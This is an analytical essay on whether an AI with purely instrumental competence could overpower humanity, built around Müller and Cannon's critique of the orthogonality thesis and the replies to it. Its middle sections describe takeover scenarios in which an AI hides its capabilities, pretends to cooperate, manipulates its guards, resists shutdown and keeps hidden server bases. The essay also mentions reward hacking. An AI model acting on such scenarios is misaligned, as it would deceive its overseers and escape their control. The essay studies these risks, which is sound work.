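# Whether purely instrumental competence suffices to overpower humanity

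## The question and the argument behind it

Instrumental competence is skill at finding and carrying out the means to given ends, including planning, prediction and strategy. A program told to win at the board game Go would show a great deal of it if it studied its opponent, bargained with her, deceived her about its plans and guarded its own power supply. It might still never consider whether winning at Go matters. Some arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity assume a system of this kind that is far more capable than any person. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) objected that such a system would be too limited to escape human control, and that an AI capable enough to escape would also be able to question its goals.

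Müller and Cannon imagine a massively improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and list the thoughts it could and could not have if those who warn of catastrophe are right. It could work out that a bribe would win the game and that robbing a bank would pay for the bribe. It could also see that it cannot win once someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. It could not think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things are more important than its winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find the line between the two lists arbitrary.

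An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake (many authors write "terminal goal"). A subgoal, or "instrumental goal", is what it pursues only as a means to a final goal. For the Go player, winning is the final goal, while money for the bribe and a supply of electricity are subgoals. An evaluative judgment is any judgment that one thing is better or more important than another, so it includes judgments about means, such as that bribery is a better route to victory than honest play. Evaluating ends is a narrower activity, in which an agent asks whether a final goal is worth pursuing and can change that goal because of the answer. A system that discussed this question fluently, but whose conduct never depended on the answer, would not be evaluating its ends.

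The debate often conflates three abilities: representing what others value, ranking one's own means and subgoals, and criticising one's own final goal. To bribe an opponent, a Go program has to represent what she values, such as how much she wants money and how much she minds cheating, but it need not share those values. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, illustrates this with the Ten Commandments. A superintelligent Go player could work out that killing all humans would violate more of the Commandments, accept this and carry on, because it cares about Go, not the Commandments. Häggström also calls a thought weakly "accessible" to a system if the system can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also conclude that it is. Moral claims would be at least weakly accessible to the Go player,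 since a superintelligence can consider anything that a human can.

Any planner regularly ranks means and subgoals. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely want to change its subgoals as it learns more. A Go player that switches from a bribe to a threat because the threat takes fewer resources has compared two options and judged one better. To criticise its final goal, it would have to ask whether to care about winning at all.

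Müller and Cannon's list of closed-off thoughts mixes these abilities. One entry is that some goals are better than others, which the Go player must believe whenever it chooses between subgoals. Another is that world domination would involve suppressing people and might make them suffer. This is mostly a prediction that a strategist could use. In "Stabbing the human hurts them, and should thus be avoided", only "should thus be avoided" goes beyond prediction. The thought that some things matter more than winning at Go differs because it puts the final goal in doubt.

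The question concerns an AI that lacks only the ability to criticise its final goal. It may model human values in detail and weigh its means carefully. An AI that could do neither would be a much weaker opponent, so proof that humans could contain it would not show whether they could contain the stronger one.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The argument that Müller and Cannon criticise has two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They trace it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so machine intelligence would grow explosively and leave human intelligence far behind. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any final goal could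 in principle be combined with nearly any level of intelligence. Without it, one could reply that a superintelligence would be ethical and therefore safe. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, one that could end the human species.

The orthogonality thesis has exceptions if taken literally. Stuart Armstrong lists some in *General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending the thesis. An agent that wants to be an idiot will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe could not function. He therefore defends a restricted version, which holds that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal of manageable complexity that does not refer to their own intelligence.

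The argument for risk could work with an even weaker premise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) roughly states the premise as the claim that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare, or about anything else in particular. The paper separates this from the claim that agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power. Müller and Cannon's two-premise version leaves the claim about power-seeking unstated.

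Müller and Cannon accept both premises, each on a suitable reading, but object that the readings differ. Defenders of the singularity claim explain superintelligence as human intelligence and more of the same. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), for instance, defines it as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest, and people think about their goals, among other things. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. They use "instrumental intelligence" for what defenders of the orthogonality thesis have in mind, which is instrumental competence. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid even though both premises are true. Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence does not help, they add, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part, while the singularity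 claim requires all of general intelligence.

The argument is valid only if both premises use the same notion of intelligence, and Müller and Cannon see a problem with each notion. If both premises concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis loses its support, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision, and a being with greater abilities of the same sort should be able to do so too. If both concern instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the AI would be a threat. Programs already play chess and Go at a superhuman level, and nobody thinks they threaten humanity. To become a threat, such a program would have to consider facts outside the game, and Müller and Cannon suspect that whatever let it do so would also let it question the game. The question of whether instrumental competence alone could put an AI out of human control arises from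 this second reading.

Häggström replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A high enough level of it would let an AI reach its goal, because the term means the ability to reach goals, and he finds it hard to name any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal. This is correct as far as it goes, but the argument also depends on whether a purely instrumental agent can reach that level. Müller and Cannon's objection is strongest as a claim that it cannot, because skill at reaching goals can grow past some point only in agents that can also criticise their goals.

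They grant, with misgivings, that a superintelligent instrumental agent is possible, and they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. But they doubt that it could overpower humanity, that is, gain control over the human future that humans cannot take back.

### The instrumental notion of intelligence

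The idea that reason serves ends which it cannot judge is usually attributed to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hume wrote that it would not be against reason to prefer "the destruction of the world to the scratching of my finger." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends, and doubts that Hume thought this was all there is to practical reason. For Hume, reason discovers truth and falsehood, and only beliefs can be true or false. A driver who takes the wrong road to Memphis has a false belief, but the intention to stay on that road is in itself neither reasonable nor unreasonable. Many philosophers therefore read Hume as a sceptic about all practical reason, including instrumental reason.

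The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) gave the notion a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence*. They compared definitions by psychologists and other experts and condensed them into a single one, on which an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals across many different environments. They did not specify the goals. In their model, an agent repeatedly sends an action to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

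One illustration is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. A cleverer player keeps count and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. The model allows for learning and strategy, but not for a player who decides that the coins are not worth having and takes up another goal, because the reward signal comes from outside the player and fixes what counts as doing well.

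This does not imply that skill at reaching goals never depends on the ability to evaluate them. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities and decline to specify which capacities produce it. If questioning its goals helped an agent collect reward across many environments, that agent would score higher on their measure. The definition remains in use. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses it among the candidates for a universal definition and notes that Legg and Hutter examined more than 70 others.

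Bostrom explicitly uses "intelligence" in the instrumental sense, to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He distinguishes this from richer notions of rationality using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational but could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom argues that an AI might likewise lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts and still exert a strong influence on the world.

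In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a similar definition, which Müller and Cannon quote. He wrote that an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. He described the standard model of his field in similar terms. Engineers build a machine that optimises, give it an objective and set it going.

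*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes the same distinction in different words. Intelligence is the ability to optimise within a given goal, and wisdom is the ability to ask whether the goal merits the effort. Müller and Cannon regard a system without the second ability as limited, whereas *Architectural Wisdom* regards its intelligence as unimpaired and the danger as greatest when the system is superintelligent. Whether the missing ability is called wisdom or counted as part of intelligence does not settle whether an AI could overpower humanity without it.

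### Possible in principle and likely to be built

The question is whether any possible system could overpower humanity through instrumental competence alone. The answer is yes if even one design would work, whether or not anyone ever builds it. How likely engineers are to build such a system is a separate question. Bostrom makes this distinction in a footnote, where he says that most combinations of final goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a goal of one's choosing.

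In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong also argues in stages, asking first whether such agents can exist at all and then whether humans could build them. He first imagines a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources who wants to make an agent that will pursue some goal effectively in the real world. Anyone who denies that a highly capable agent could have that goal must say that this designer would fail, and that a whole society working for a million years would fail too. This puts a heavy burden on critics of the orthogonality thesis. But the argument is about which goals an agent can have. The designer's success would not show that an agent can be highly competent without being able to criticise its goals, because an agent might be able to criticise a bizarre goal and still keep it.

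Heylighen (2026), a critic of the argument, makes claims about both existing and possible systems in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, pick up human values along with human knowledge because they learn from human writing. He says that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will not propose human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. Even if he is right, this describes the models that companies build now, and a different design might behave differently.

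Heylighen's broader claim does concern what is possible. He argues that an agent with one rigid goal and no other values would have to search every sequence of steps that might serve the goal, which no computer could do. For example, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2000 different 500-word answers. On his account, real intelligence copes because it uses values learned from experience to identify what is relevant and ignores the rest without examining it.

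But Heylighen uses "values" for systematic preferences of any kind, which would include a chess player's sense that one line of play looks more promising than another. Such preferences rank means and subgoals. His argument gives good reason to think that a capable AI would need to make many evaluative judgments, but an AI that lacks only the ability to criticise its final goal can still make them. To rule that AI out, he would have to show that an agent unable to revise its final goal also could not tell what is relevant. Müller and Cannon's suspicion about programs that look beyond the game comes close to that stronger claim.

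## What overpowering humanity would require

An AI that could not criticise its final goal would still have to defeat people who resisted it. Working out what that would take helps show where the missing ability might matter. Nobody has seen an AI overpower humanity, so the evidence comes mostly from scenario analysis. Analysts assume a system with certain abilities, set out steps by which it could gain control, and assess whether each step is possible.

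A good scenario can show that a route exists and which abilities it uses. It is poor evidence of how likely the route is, because every added detail is another thing that might not happen. Refuting one scenario doesn't establish safety either, since a capable opponent might find another way. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom offers his scenarios as illustrations and tells readers not to fixate on the details. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) tried to estimate the likelihood by splitting the argument into six premises and giving each a probability. He estimated a chance of about 5 percent that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, called the figure highly unstable, and raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. Experiments on persuasion, trials of AI systems doing research, and records of AI agents at work are better evidence of how close existing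 systems are to managing any one step.

Scenarios are also limited because they assume the AI's abilities without showing how it could acquire them, which bears directly on Müller and Cannon's objection. A story about a great strategist that never questions its goals would seem just as plausible even if a machine could become a great strategist only by also becoming able to question its goals.

### Bostrom's six capacities

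Bostrom's main scenario begins with researchers who build an AI that can improve itself. It becomes better at designing AI than they are, and its abilities grow rapidly. It then makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it is, pretends to cooperate, and gathers money and computing power. Once it is strong enough not to need secrecy, it acts openly.

Bostrom describes what such a system would need in terms of six capacities: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. He calls them "superpowers" when a system has them to an extreme degree. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, points out that the standard is relative. For example, an AI has the technology research superpower only if it is substantially better at such research than the rest of civilisation combined.

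Self-improvement mainly requires the ability to rank means. An AI that rewrites its own code has to decide which experiments to spend computing time on and whether the new version is better than the old one. It can use its final goal as the standard. For an AI that plays Go, the better version is the one that wins more games. Hacking is similar, since the attacker looks for flaws in software and chooses among them by the effort and risk of discovery involved. Tricking an employee into giving up a password would also require some understanding of what the employee wants and fears.

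Social manipulation depends most on representing what others value. Bostrom's AI might use manipulation to persuade the people guarding an isolated computer to connect it to the internet, to recruit human helpers, or to sway governments. Economic production draws on the same ability, because a business earns money by supplying what people will pay for. It also involves constantly ranking the means to an end.

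Strategy requires both modeling what opponents are after and setting priorities among subgoals, including dropping those that no longer serve the plan. Technology research mostly involves ranking, as when researchers decide which designs look promising, which test to run next, and when the evidence is good enough to build something.

None of the six clearly requires an agent to criticise its final goal. Strategy and research are the most doubtful cases. A strategist has to notice when the problem has changed, and a researcher has to choose which problems are worth solving. One could argue that both skills come from the same source as the ability to ask whether the war or the research is worth continuing.

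Bostrom himself doubts that the capacities can be neatly separated. He can imagine an engineering AI that lacks every other skill, but he notes that it might need broad abilities to interpret requests, foresee how a design would behave in use, cope with faults and obtain materials. This supports part of Müller and Cannon's suspicion, because an AI able to do dangerous engineering might have to understand much besides engineering. But interpreting a request requires knowing what the requester wants, and an AI can know that without asking whether its own goal is good.

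Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reduce such lists to two kinds of work in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they describe intelligence as prediction and steering. Prediction is working out what will happen before it is observable, and steering is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. A swindler predicts how a victim will react to a story and steers by telling the story that ends in a payment. Good predictors of the same event should agree, but equally good steerers may pursue quite different outcomes. This notion of intelligence is instrumental because the choice of outcome is not part of the skill. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, it leaves open whether a system that steers very well would also examine the outcomes it pursues.

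### A few capacities, or many copies

An AI might not have to excel at everything on Bostrom's list. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power today, such as research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. He does not require superintelligence, or even human-level ability at every task. Dung agrees in a footnote to *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that superiority in some strategically important domains might be enough to overpower humanity.

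One reason to believe this is that a system can use the capacities it has to make up for those it lacks. A system that is very good at AI research could build the social skills it lacks, as *Superintelligence 8* notes. Money can buy expertise, and human accomplices can do what the AI cannot. Bostrom retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs molecular machinery, orders the ingredients from commercial laboratories, and uses payment or deception to get somebody to mix them. Only the science in this story exceeds human ability, since ordinary fraudsters already find gullible accomplices.

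Neither Carlsmith nor Dung identifies the minimum capacities an AI would need to overpower humanity. Carlsmith doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he deliberately sets his own low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening. He also requires that the system make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that this model be accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power. For instance, the system should be able to predict what would happen if it resisted being shut down about as well as people can. AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board. An AI could meet Carlsmith's criteria without ever evaluating its ends, unless the skills he describes turn out to depend on the ability to do so.

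Holden Karnofsky dropped the assumption of superhuman skill in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that a company trains one system that can do almost any job a person could do remotely from a computer. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system, so the same computers could afterwards run a great many copies. His figures, adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, are 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

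The company could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then multiply further by earning money to rent more computers or by finding ways to run on less computation. Karnofsky concludes that a population of this size with human-like skills would be a threat to civilisation if it set out to disempower humanity.

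The estimate depends on how much computation training takes relative to running a copy. If running a copy took ten times as much computation and training took the same amount, the number of copies would fall to about 30 million. Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies all want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do so. Without coordination, hundreds of millions of AIs would not be an army, just as hundreds of millions of people are not.

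Karnofsky's argument lowers the level of skill that an AI would need to overpower humanity. A strong version of Müller and Cannon's objection holds that instrumental skill can grow past some point only in agents that question their goals. To protect humanity from an army of copies, that point would have to lie below the human level. But Karnofsky gives his copies the abilities of human scientists and engineers, who can question their goals. His argument from numbers does not show that anyone could build copies that have these skills but don't question their goals.

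### Obstacles and defences

Such scenarios can assume too quickly that a capable AI would also be powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A program might be excellent at trading shares but have no influence on the market until somebody gives it an account. On their reading, people who fear superintelligence expect power to follow from capability and hope to keep a powerful AI safe by giving it harmless goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining so much power, for instance by limiting their permissions, monitoring them and keeping people in charge of important decisions. They also expect AI to spread slowly, which would give institutions time to adapt.

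*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the same step. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to a slight expansion of the faculties that other animals have. Davis replies that brain size increased much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to us what we are to mice, but Davis asks whether it might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, grants a similar point, that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

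Factories and power stations take time to build, and the speed of many experiments is limited by how fast the organisms or materials involved change. Even an AI with a perfect plan would have to wait for results, and people might notice what it was doing in the meantime. Bostrom's fastest scenarios avoid these delays by relying on technology that does not yet exist, such as self-replicating molecular factories.

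People would also defend themselves with AI. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AIs under human control could reduce a hostile AI's advantage even if they were weaker than it, and that if several advanced AIs competed for power, people could ally with some against the others. An attack would then be risky, and the AI might get more of what it wanted through trade. Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power would help if AIs everywhere had goals unlike ours and coordinated with one another. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AIs relative to that of humans, and many of the defenders' own AIs might side against them.

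Much therefore depends on whether AIs would cooperate with each other more readily than with people. Bales thinks the answer depends on whether AIs can reason in the way that cooperation requires, whether humans have anything to offer them, and whether AIs have better means of reaching agreements among themselves. Reasoning alone cannot settle the question, and Bales does not try to settle it.

All these obstacles, such as the time needed to build a power station, would hinder an AI that questions its goals just as much as one that does not. They are good reasons to doubt the singularity claim, the premise that superintelligent AI would be out of human control, but they give little support to the narrower view that instrumental competence in particular would fall short.

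### From damage to loss of control

A purely instrumental AI might do terrible harm even if it could not overpower humanity. Müller and Cannon concede this, and they count any event that does very large and lasting damage as catastrophic, whether or not it ends the human species. If an AI attacked a country's electricity grid and cut off power for months, many people might die. But if engineers could then delete the program and rebuild the grid, humanity would have suffered a catastrophe without losing control of its future.

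Humans can also lose control with little damage. Bales distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment, including "domination", in which AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people; "incapacitation", in which people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves; and "disenfranchisement", in which humans lose influence over the course of civilisation. In one of his examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems take over the rest of the galaxy and decide what happens there. If humans could not reverse their disenfranchisement, they would have lost control over their future in the sense that matters here.

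Damage becomes a lasting loss of control mainly when the AI resists correction. Carlsmith gives the example of a nuclear accident, whose contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. An AI that did harm without seeking power would have only the power it already had, and would not fight to keep it when people stepped in. A power-seeking AI would work against the repairs, perhaps with more skill than the people making them.

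The AIs' resistance would also have to succeed. Karnofsky notes that if people saw what was happening, they could attack or switch off the sites housing most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need at least one base safe from shutdown. They might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. From such a base they could earn money, develop weapons and win allies until humans hesitated to attack, as states hesitate to attack many small countries today. Humans would lose control permanently only if the AIs could also keep their hardware and energy supply running, either by themselves or with human labour they could count on.

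An AI would also need a goal that gave it a reason to overpower humanity. Bales contrasts narrow goals with goals that cover long periods and large scales. A Go program that wanted to win this afternoon's game would have little reason to overpower anyone. One that wanted to win as many games as possible, for ever, could always benefit from more computers and fewer interruptions. Bales accepts that the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems become radically more capable than people and pursue such unbounded goals, but he considers the existing arguments that they will do so speculative.

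An AI can resist correction without having a view on whether its goal is worth pursuing, but it has to understand that people might stop it and that it would then fail to achieve the goal. A program that models only the game of Go cannot understand this, so it would first have to start considering things outside the game.

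## Whether looking beyond the task leads to questioning the goal

A chess program that beats every human player is still harmless, because it can only act within the game. As Müller and Cannon point out, it has no information about the rest of the world, not even what the pieces look like. Their central argument is about what would have to change before such a program could threaten anyone.

They borrow a scenario from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in which a computer whose goal is to play the best possible chess comes to reason much like the improved AlphaGo. After a lot of self-improvement, it looks for more computing power, studies its opponents' psychology to find ways to weaken their play, and concludes that the safest course is to redirect all energy supplies to itself or to kill all humans.

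Almost everything in this story happens off the board. Müller and Cannon describe this as stepping out of a frame, which is roughly the range of things an agent treats as relevant to its problem. They take the word from the frame problem, the puzzle of how an agent determines what is relevant without checking everything it knows. They consider moving between narrower and wider frames an important feature of general intelligence, and they quote Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, as saying that intelligence can "jump out of the task which it is performing".

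According to this argument, an AI that cannot see past its task is no threat to humanity. To become one, it would have to recognise that things outside the task are relevant. But an agent with such a broad sense of relevance should also see that it is relevant to ask whether its goal is any good. Nothing about this ability explains why it would stop short of that question, so the limit that defenders of the orthogonality thesis need looks arbitrary. If the AI can ask the question, it might change its goal because of the answer, as people sometimes do.

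Much depends here on the word "relevant", because a fact is relevant only to some question. Electricity is relevant to winning at chess, since a computer without power can't make moves. Whether chess matters is relevant to deciding how to spend one's time, but it has no obvious bearing on how to win. A program could take into account every fact that affects its chances of winning, and so have an enormous frame, without ever using the idea that chess is a waste of electricity. It might take into account that the people paying for the electricity could come to think so, because that could affect its chances of winning.

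Müller and Cannon also give examples of people who step outside a game of chess. An adult playing a young child may let the child win so that both enjoy themselves, or may feel obliged to stop because something more important has come up. These adults are weighing victory against other things they already care about, such as the child's pleasure, rather than looking for more ways to win. An agent that cared only about winning could understand the situation equally well and have nothing to weigh against winning. People who take a wider view can also reach different conclusions. When Müller and Cannon posted their paper for discussion on an online forum in 2021, one reader remarked that another parent might play to win, to teach the child that the world is hard.

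### The soldier and the general

To illustrate moving between frames, Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. He considers many things, including his own survival, but always in service of those orders, and his problem never changes much beyond "fight and stay alive". The general must keep working out what the problem is, because events on the battlefield change what matters. She may even realise that it is better to withdraw and lose a battle to win the war. They say that an account of intelligence that describes both as solving problems misses the difference between doing well within one frame and moving between many.

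The difference is real, and an AI that wanted to overpower humanity would have to think more like the general than like the soldier. But the general's aim of winning the war never changes. Winning the battle was a subgoal, and she gives it up because it is not worth the losses to the war effort. A strategist with purely instrumental competence would do the same, and would be a poor strategist otherwise. As it stands, the example favours the critics of Müller and Cannon's argument, because the general constantly redefines her problem while her final goal stays fixed.

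It would help Müller and Cannon's case if the general asked whether her country should be fighting at all, decided that it should not, and resigned. Real generals can do this. But Müller and Cannon need a reason to think that a general who could not do it would also be worse at judging when to withdraw, and the story doesn't provide one.

One could extend the example in their favour. For most generals, winning the war is presumably a subgoal too. A general who won by ruining the country she was defending would have failed, because the point of the war was to keep the country safe. She can ask whether a battle helps win the war, whether the war keeps the country safe, and perhaps what that safety is for. If she uses the same ability at each step, it is hard to see why an AI with that ability would stop at whichever goal its designers had labelled final.

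But each of these judgments depends on a higher goal. She judges the battle by the war, and the war by the safety of the country. The final goal has no higher goal to be judged by, so skill at judging means by their ends is not enough to question it. An agent could question its final goal only if it had some other standard, such as a second goal that conflicted with the first. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. An agent with one final goal would have no such conflict to prompt doubt. In the 2021 discussion, they accepted that it is an open question whether an agent must keep some goal fixed in order to judge anything at all, and said that they had no theory of this.

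The foot soldier example raises a further difficulty for Müller and Cannon. Stuart Russell has argued that a robot told to fetch coffee would protect itself without any survival instinct, because it would realise that it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. For Müller and Cannon, an AI that could realise this would already have widened the frame, and so could seemingly reflect on its goals too. Yet their foot soldier also thinks about survival as a means, and they use him to illustrate the narrow kind of intelligence. They could reply that staying alive is already part of the soldier's problem, whereas the robot has to discover that survival matters. That discovery requires a model of the world that includes the robot and its off switch, which no chess program has. But such a model only covers more of the world, which does not by itself lead the robot to question whether it should fetch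 coffee.

### Considering a thought and accepting it

The list of thoughts that an improved AlphaGo could and could not have is meant to make the line between them look absurd. The list rules out the thoughts that it is responsible for its actions, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, everything else being equal, and that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. But an intelligent Go player without any moral concern would have its own reasons to accept much of this. Inconsistent goals would make it work against itself. It would also know that people hold those who break promises responsible and stop dealing with them, which matters to a player who needs accomplices. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis would have a serious problem if they really had to deny it all these thoughts.

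Häggström denies that they have to, since every item on the list is at least weakly accessible to a superintelligence. Whether an item is also strongly accessible, meaning that the AI would come to believe it, depends on whether it is true. He adds to the list the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese. The more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to accept this, because intelligence includes not being taken in by falsehoods. So the Go player's intelligence may be the reason it fails to conclude that killing all humans, everything else being equal, has negative utility. For this player, "negative utility" means fewer victories at Go. Keeping everything else equal includes keeping the number of victories equal, so the killing has a utility of exactly zero.

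This reply assumes that "utility" means the player's own utility. In the 2021 discussion, Müller and Cannon explained that they had meant the word in the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's sense, in which a world with more pleasure and less pain is better. They wanted agreement only that this idea is worth considering, which they thought the orthogonality thesis ruled out. A reader answered, correctly, that the thesis is only that agents need not be moved by such an idea, and doesn't restrict what they can consider. Even if "utility" has Bentham's meaning, the Go player could respond as it did to the Ten Commandments, unless a true moral belief would by itself motivate it. Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey.

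Another reader went through the list with a thought experiment. Suppose you learn that during the night somebody locked everyone in secret prisons and put you in a lifelike simulation, where the people around you are unconscious puppets. There is a Go board somewhere in the simulation. If white wins the game, everyone goes free, and if black wins, all of humanity, including your children, will be tortured forever. You are playing white, and you are certain that all this is true.

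You would now accept every thought supposedly open to the dangerous AI. You would rob a bank to bribe your opponent, avoid being switched off, gather as much power as you could, and get rid of any puppets who might help black. You would give little consideration to the thoughts on the other half of the list. Winning by superior play might be more honourable, but you would care about honour only as far as your reputation affected the game. You would also think that nothing could be more important than winning at Go.

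The player in this story is a normal adult who can reflect on her goals as well as anyone, so thinking this ruthlessly does not require a stunted mind. But the story doesn't show that an AI's bizarre goal would survive reflection. Her goal survives only because it is an excellent one, and she is attending to what matters most to her when she ignores the rules of fair play. The reader was aware of something like this. He explained that the false belief about puppets was needed to get human readers into the right state of mind, whereas a real Go maximiser would not care about people even without that belief, just as someone playing the video game Breakout doesn't care about hurting the coloured blocks.

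He also raised the possibility, which he did not believe, that caring only about Go would not survive reflection, but that an AI busy with other things might not reflect until 30 million years after destroying all life. This seriously weakens any reassurance from the argument about frames. Even if every agent that could widen the frame could also question its goal, humanity would be safe only if the agent did so in time, reached a conclusion favourable to us, and acted on it.

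### Reflection that leaves the goal alone

Müller and Cannon consider four ways a superintelligent AI might fail to act on reflection about its goals: it might be unable to reflect on them, be able to but never do so, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. They reject all four because people sometimes do act on such reflection. This shows that some intelligent beings can do so, but it is much weaker evidence that every being of at least human intelligence would.

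Häggström rules out two of the four cases. A superintelligence would be able to reflect on its final goal, because by definition it has every cognitive ability that people have. It also could not revise its goal without acting on the new one, since he defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often an AI would reflect on its final goal. People seem to benefit from stepping back and looking at their lives from outside, and they do it more often than less intelligent animals do, but he suspects that the answer depends on how engineers design the AI. His main answer is that the AI would reflect and keep its goal, because it would judge any replacement by the goal it had at the time. A paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice led to. He allows for exceptions, such as a threat from a stronger AI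 that made changing the goal the best way to get paperclips.

It is debatable whether this AI can reflect on its goal. It can consider the idea that paperclips are not worth making, but it judges that idea only by the number of paperclips. If reflecting on a goal means judging it by some other standard, Häggström's AI is unable to do so, a case he had ruled out by definition. This would not make the AI any less dangerous. But it does narrow the dispute, because Müller and Cannon could accept his description of how such an agent would reason and still doubt that it could match human abilities in everything else.

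The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips and must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. He later acknowledged that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he was defending. The same reasoning would undermine the example of the general. If she resigned in protest, one could insist that winning the war had only ever been a subgoal, and then no behaviour would count as revising a final goal. To avoid this, one has to identify the final goal independently of what the agent ends up doing, for instance by looking at how it was built or trained.

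### Ability and motive

Dung explains why the two sides misunderstand each other. He argues that the orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering questions about what one ought to do, and might write the best papers in ethics, yet have no motive to act on its conclusions. Dung applies the same distinction to reflection. Müller and Cannon give good reasons to expect that a superintelligence could reconsider its goal, but it might not want to change it, because a change would usually be a loss when judged by that goal. Dung compares this to wanting your football team to win, which switching your support to the other side would be a bad way to achieve.

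Dung doesn't deny that intelligence can help with morality. In his summary of the paper, he cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is only weak evidence, since many of the scientists who left were Jewish and had reasons to leave that didn't depend on unusual moral insight. The scientists were also human, and most humans already care about other people. Better reasoning can help them work out what that concern implies, but whether it could produce the concern in an agent that had none is a separate question.

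Humans remain an awkward case for this view because they seem to revise even their final goals. Dung replies that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This is not very convincing as it stands. Hunger strikers sometimes starve to death for a cause, so if the drive for food is a final goal, people can at least let something else override it. Dung also replies that people and AI systems may differ. Most leading AI systems go through reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a reward that its developers have defined. The developers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become excellent at obtaining it. Game-playing programs often collect reward through some exploit, such as moving in circles indefinitely, instead of playing the game as intended, and their skill does not lead them to question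 the reward.

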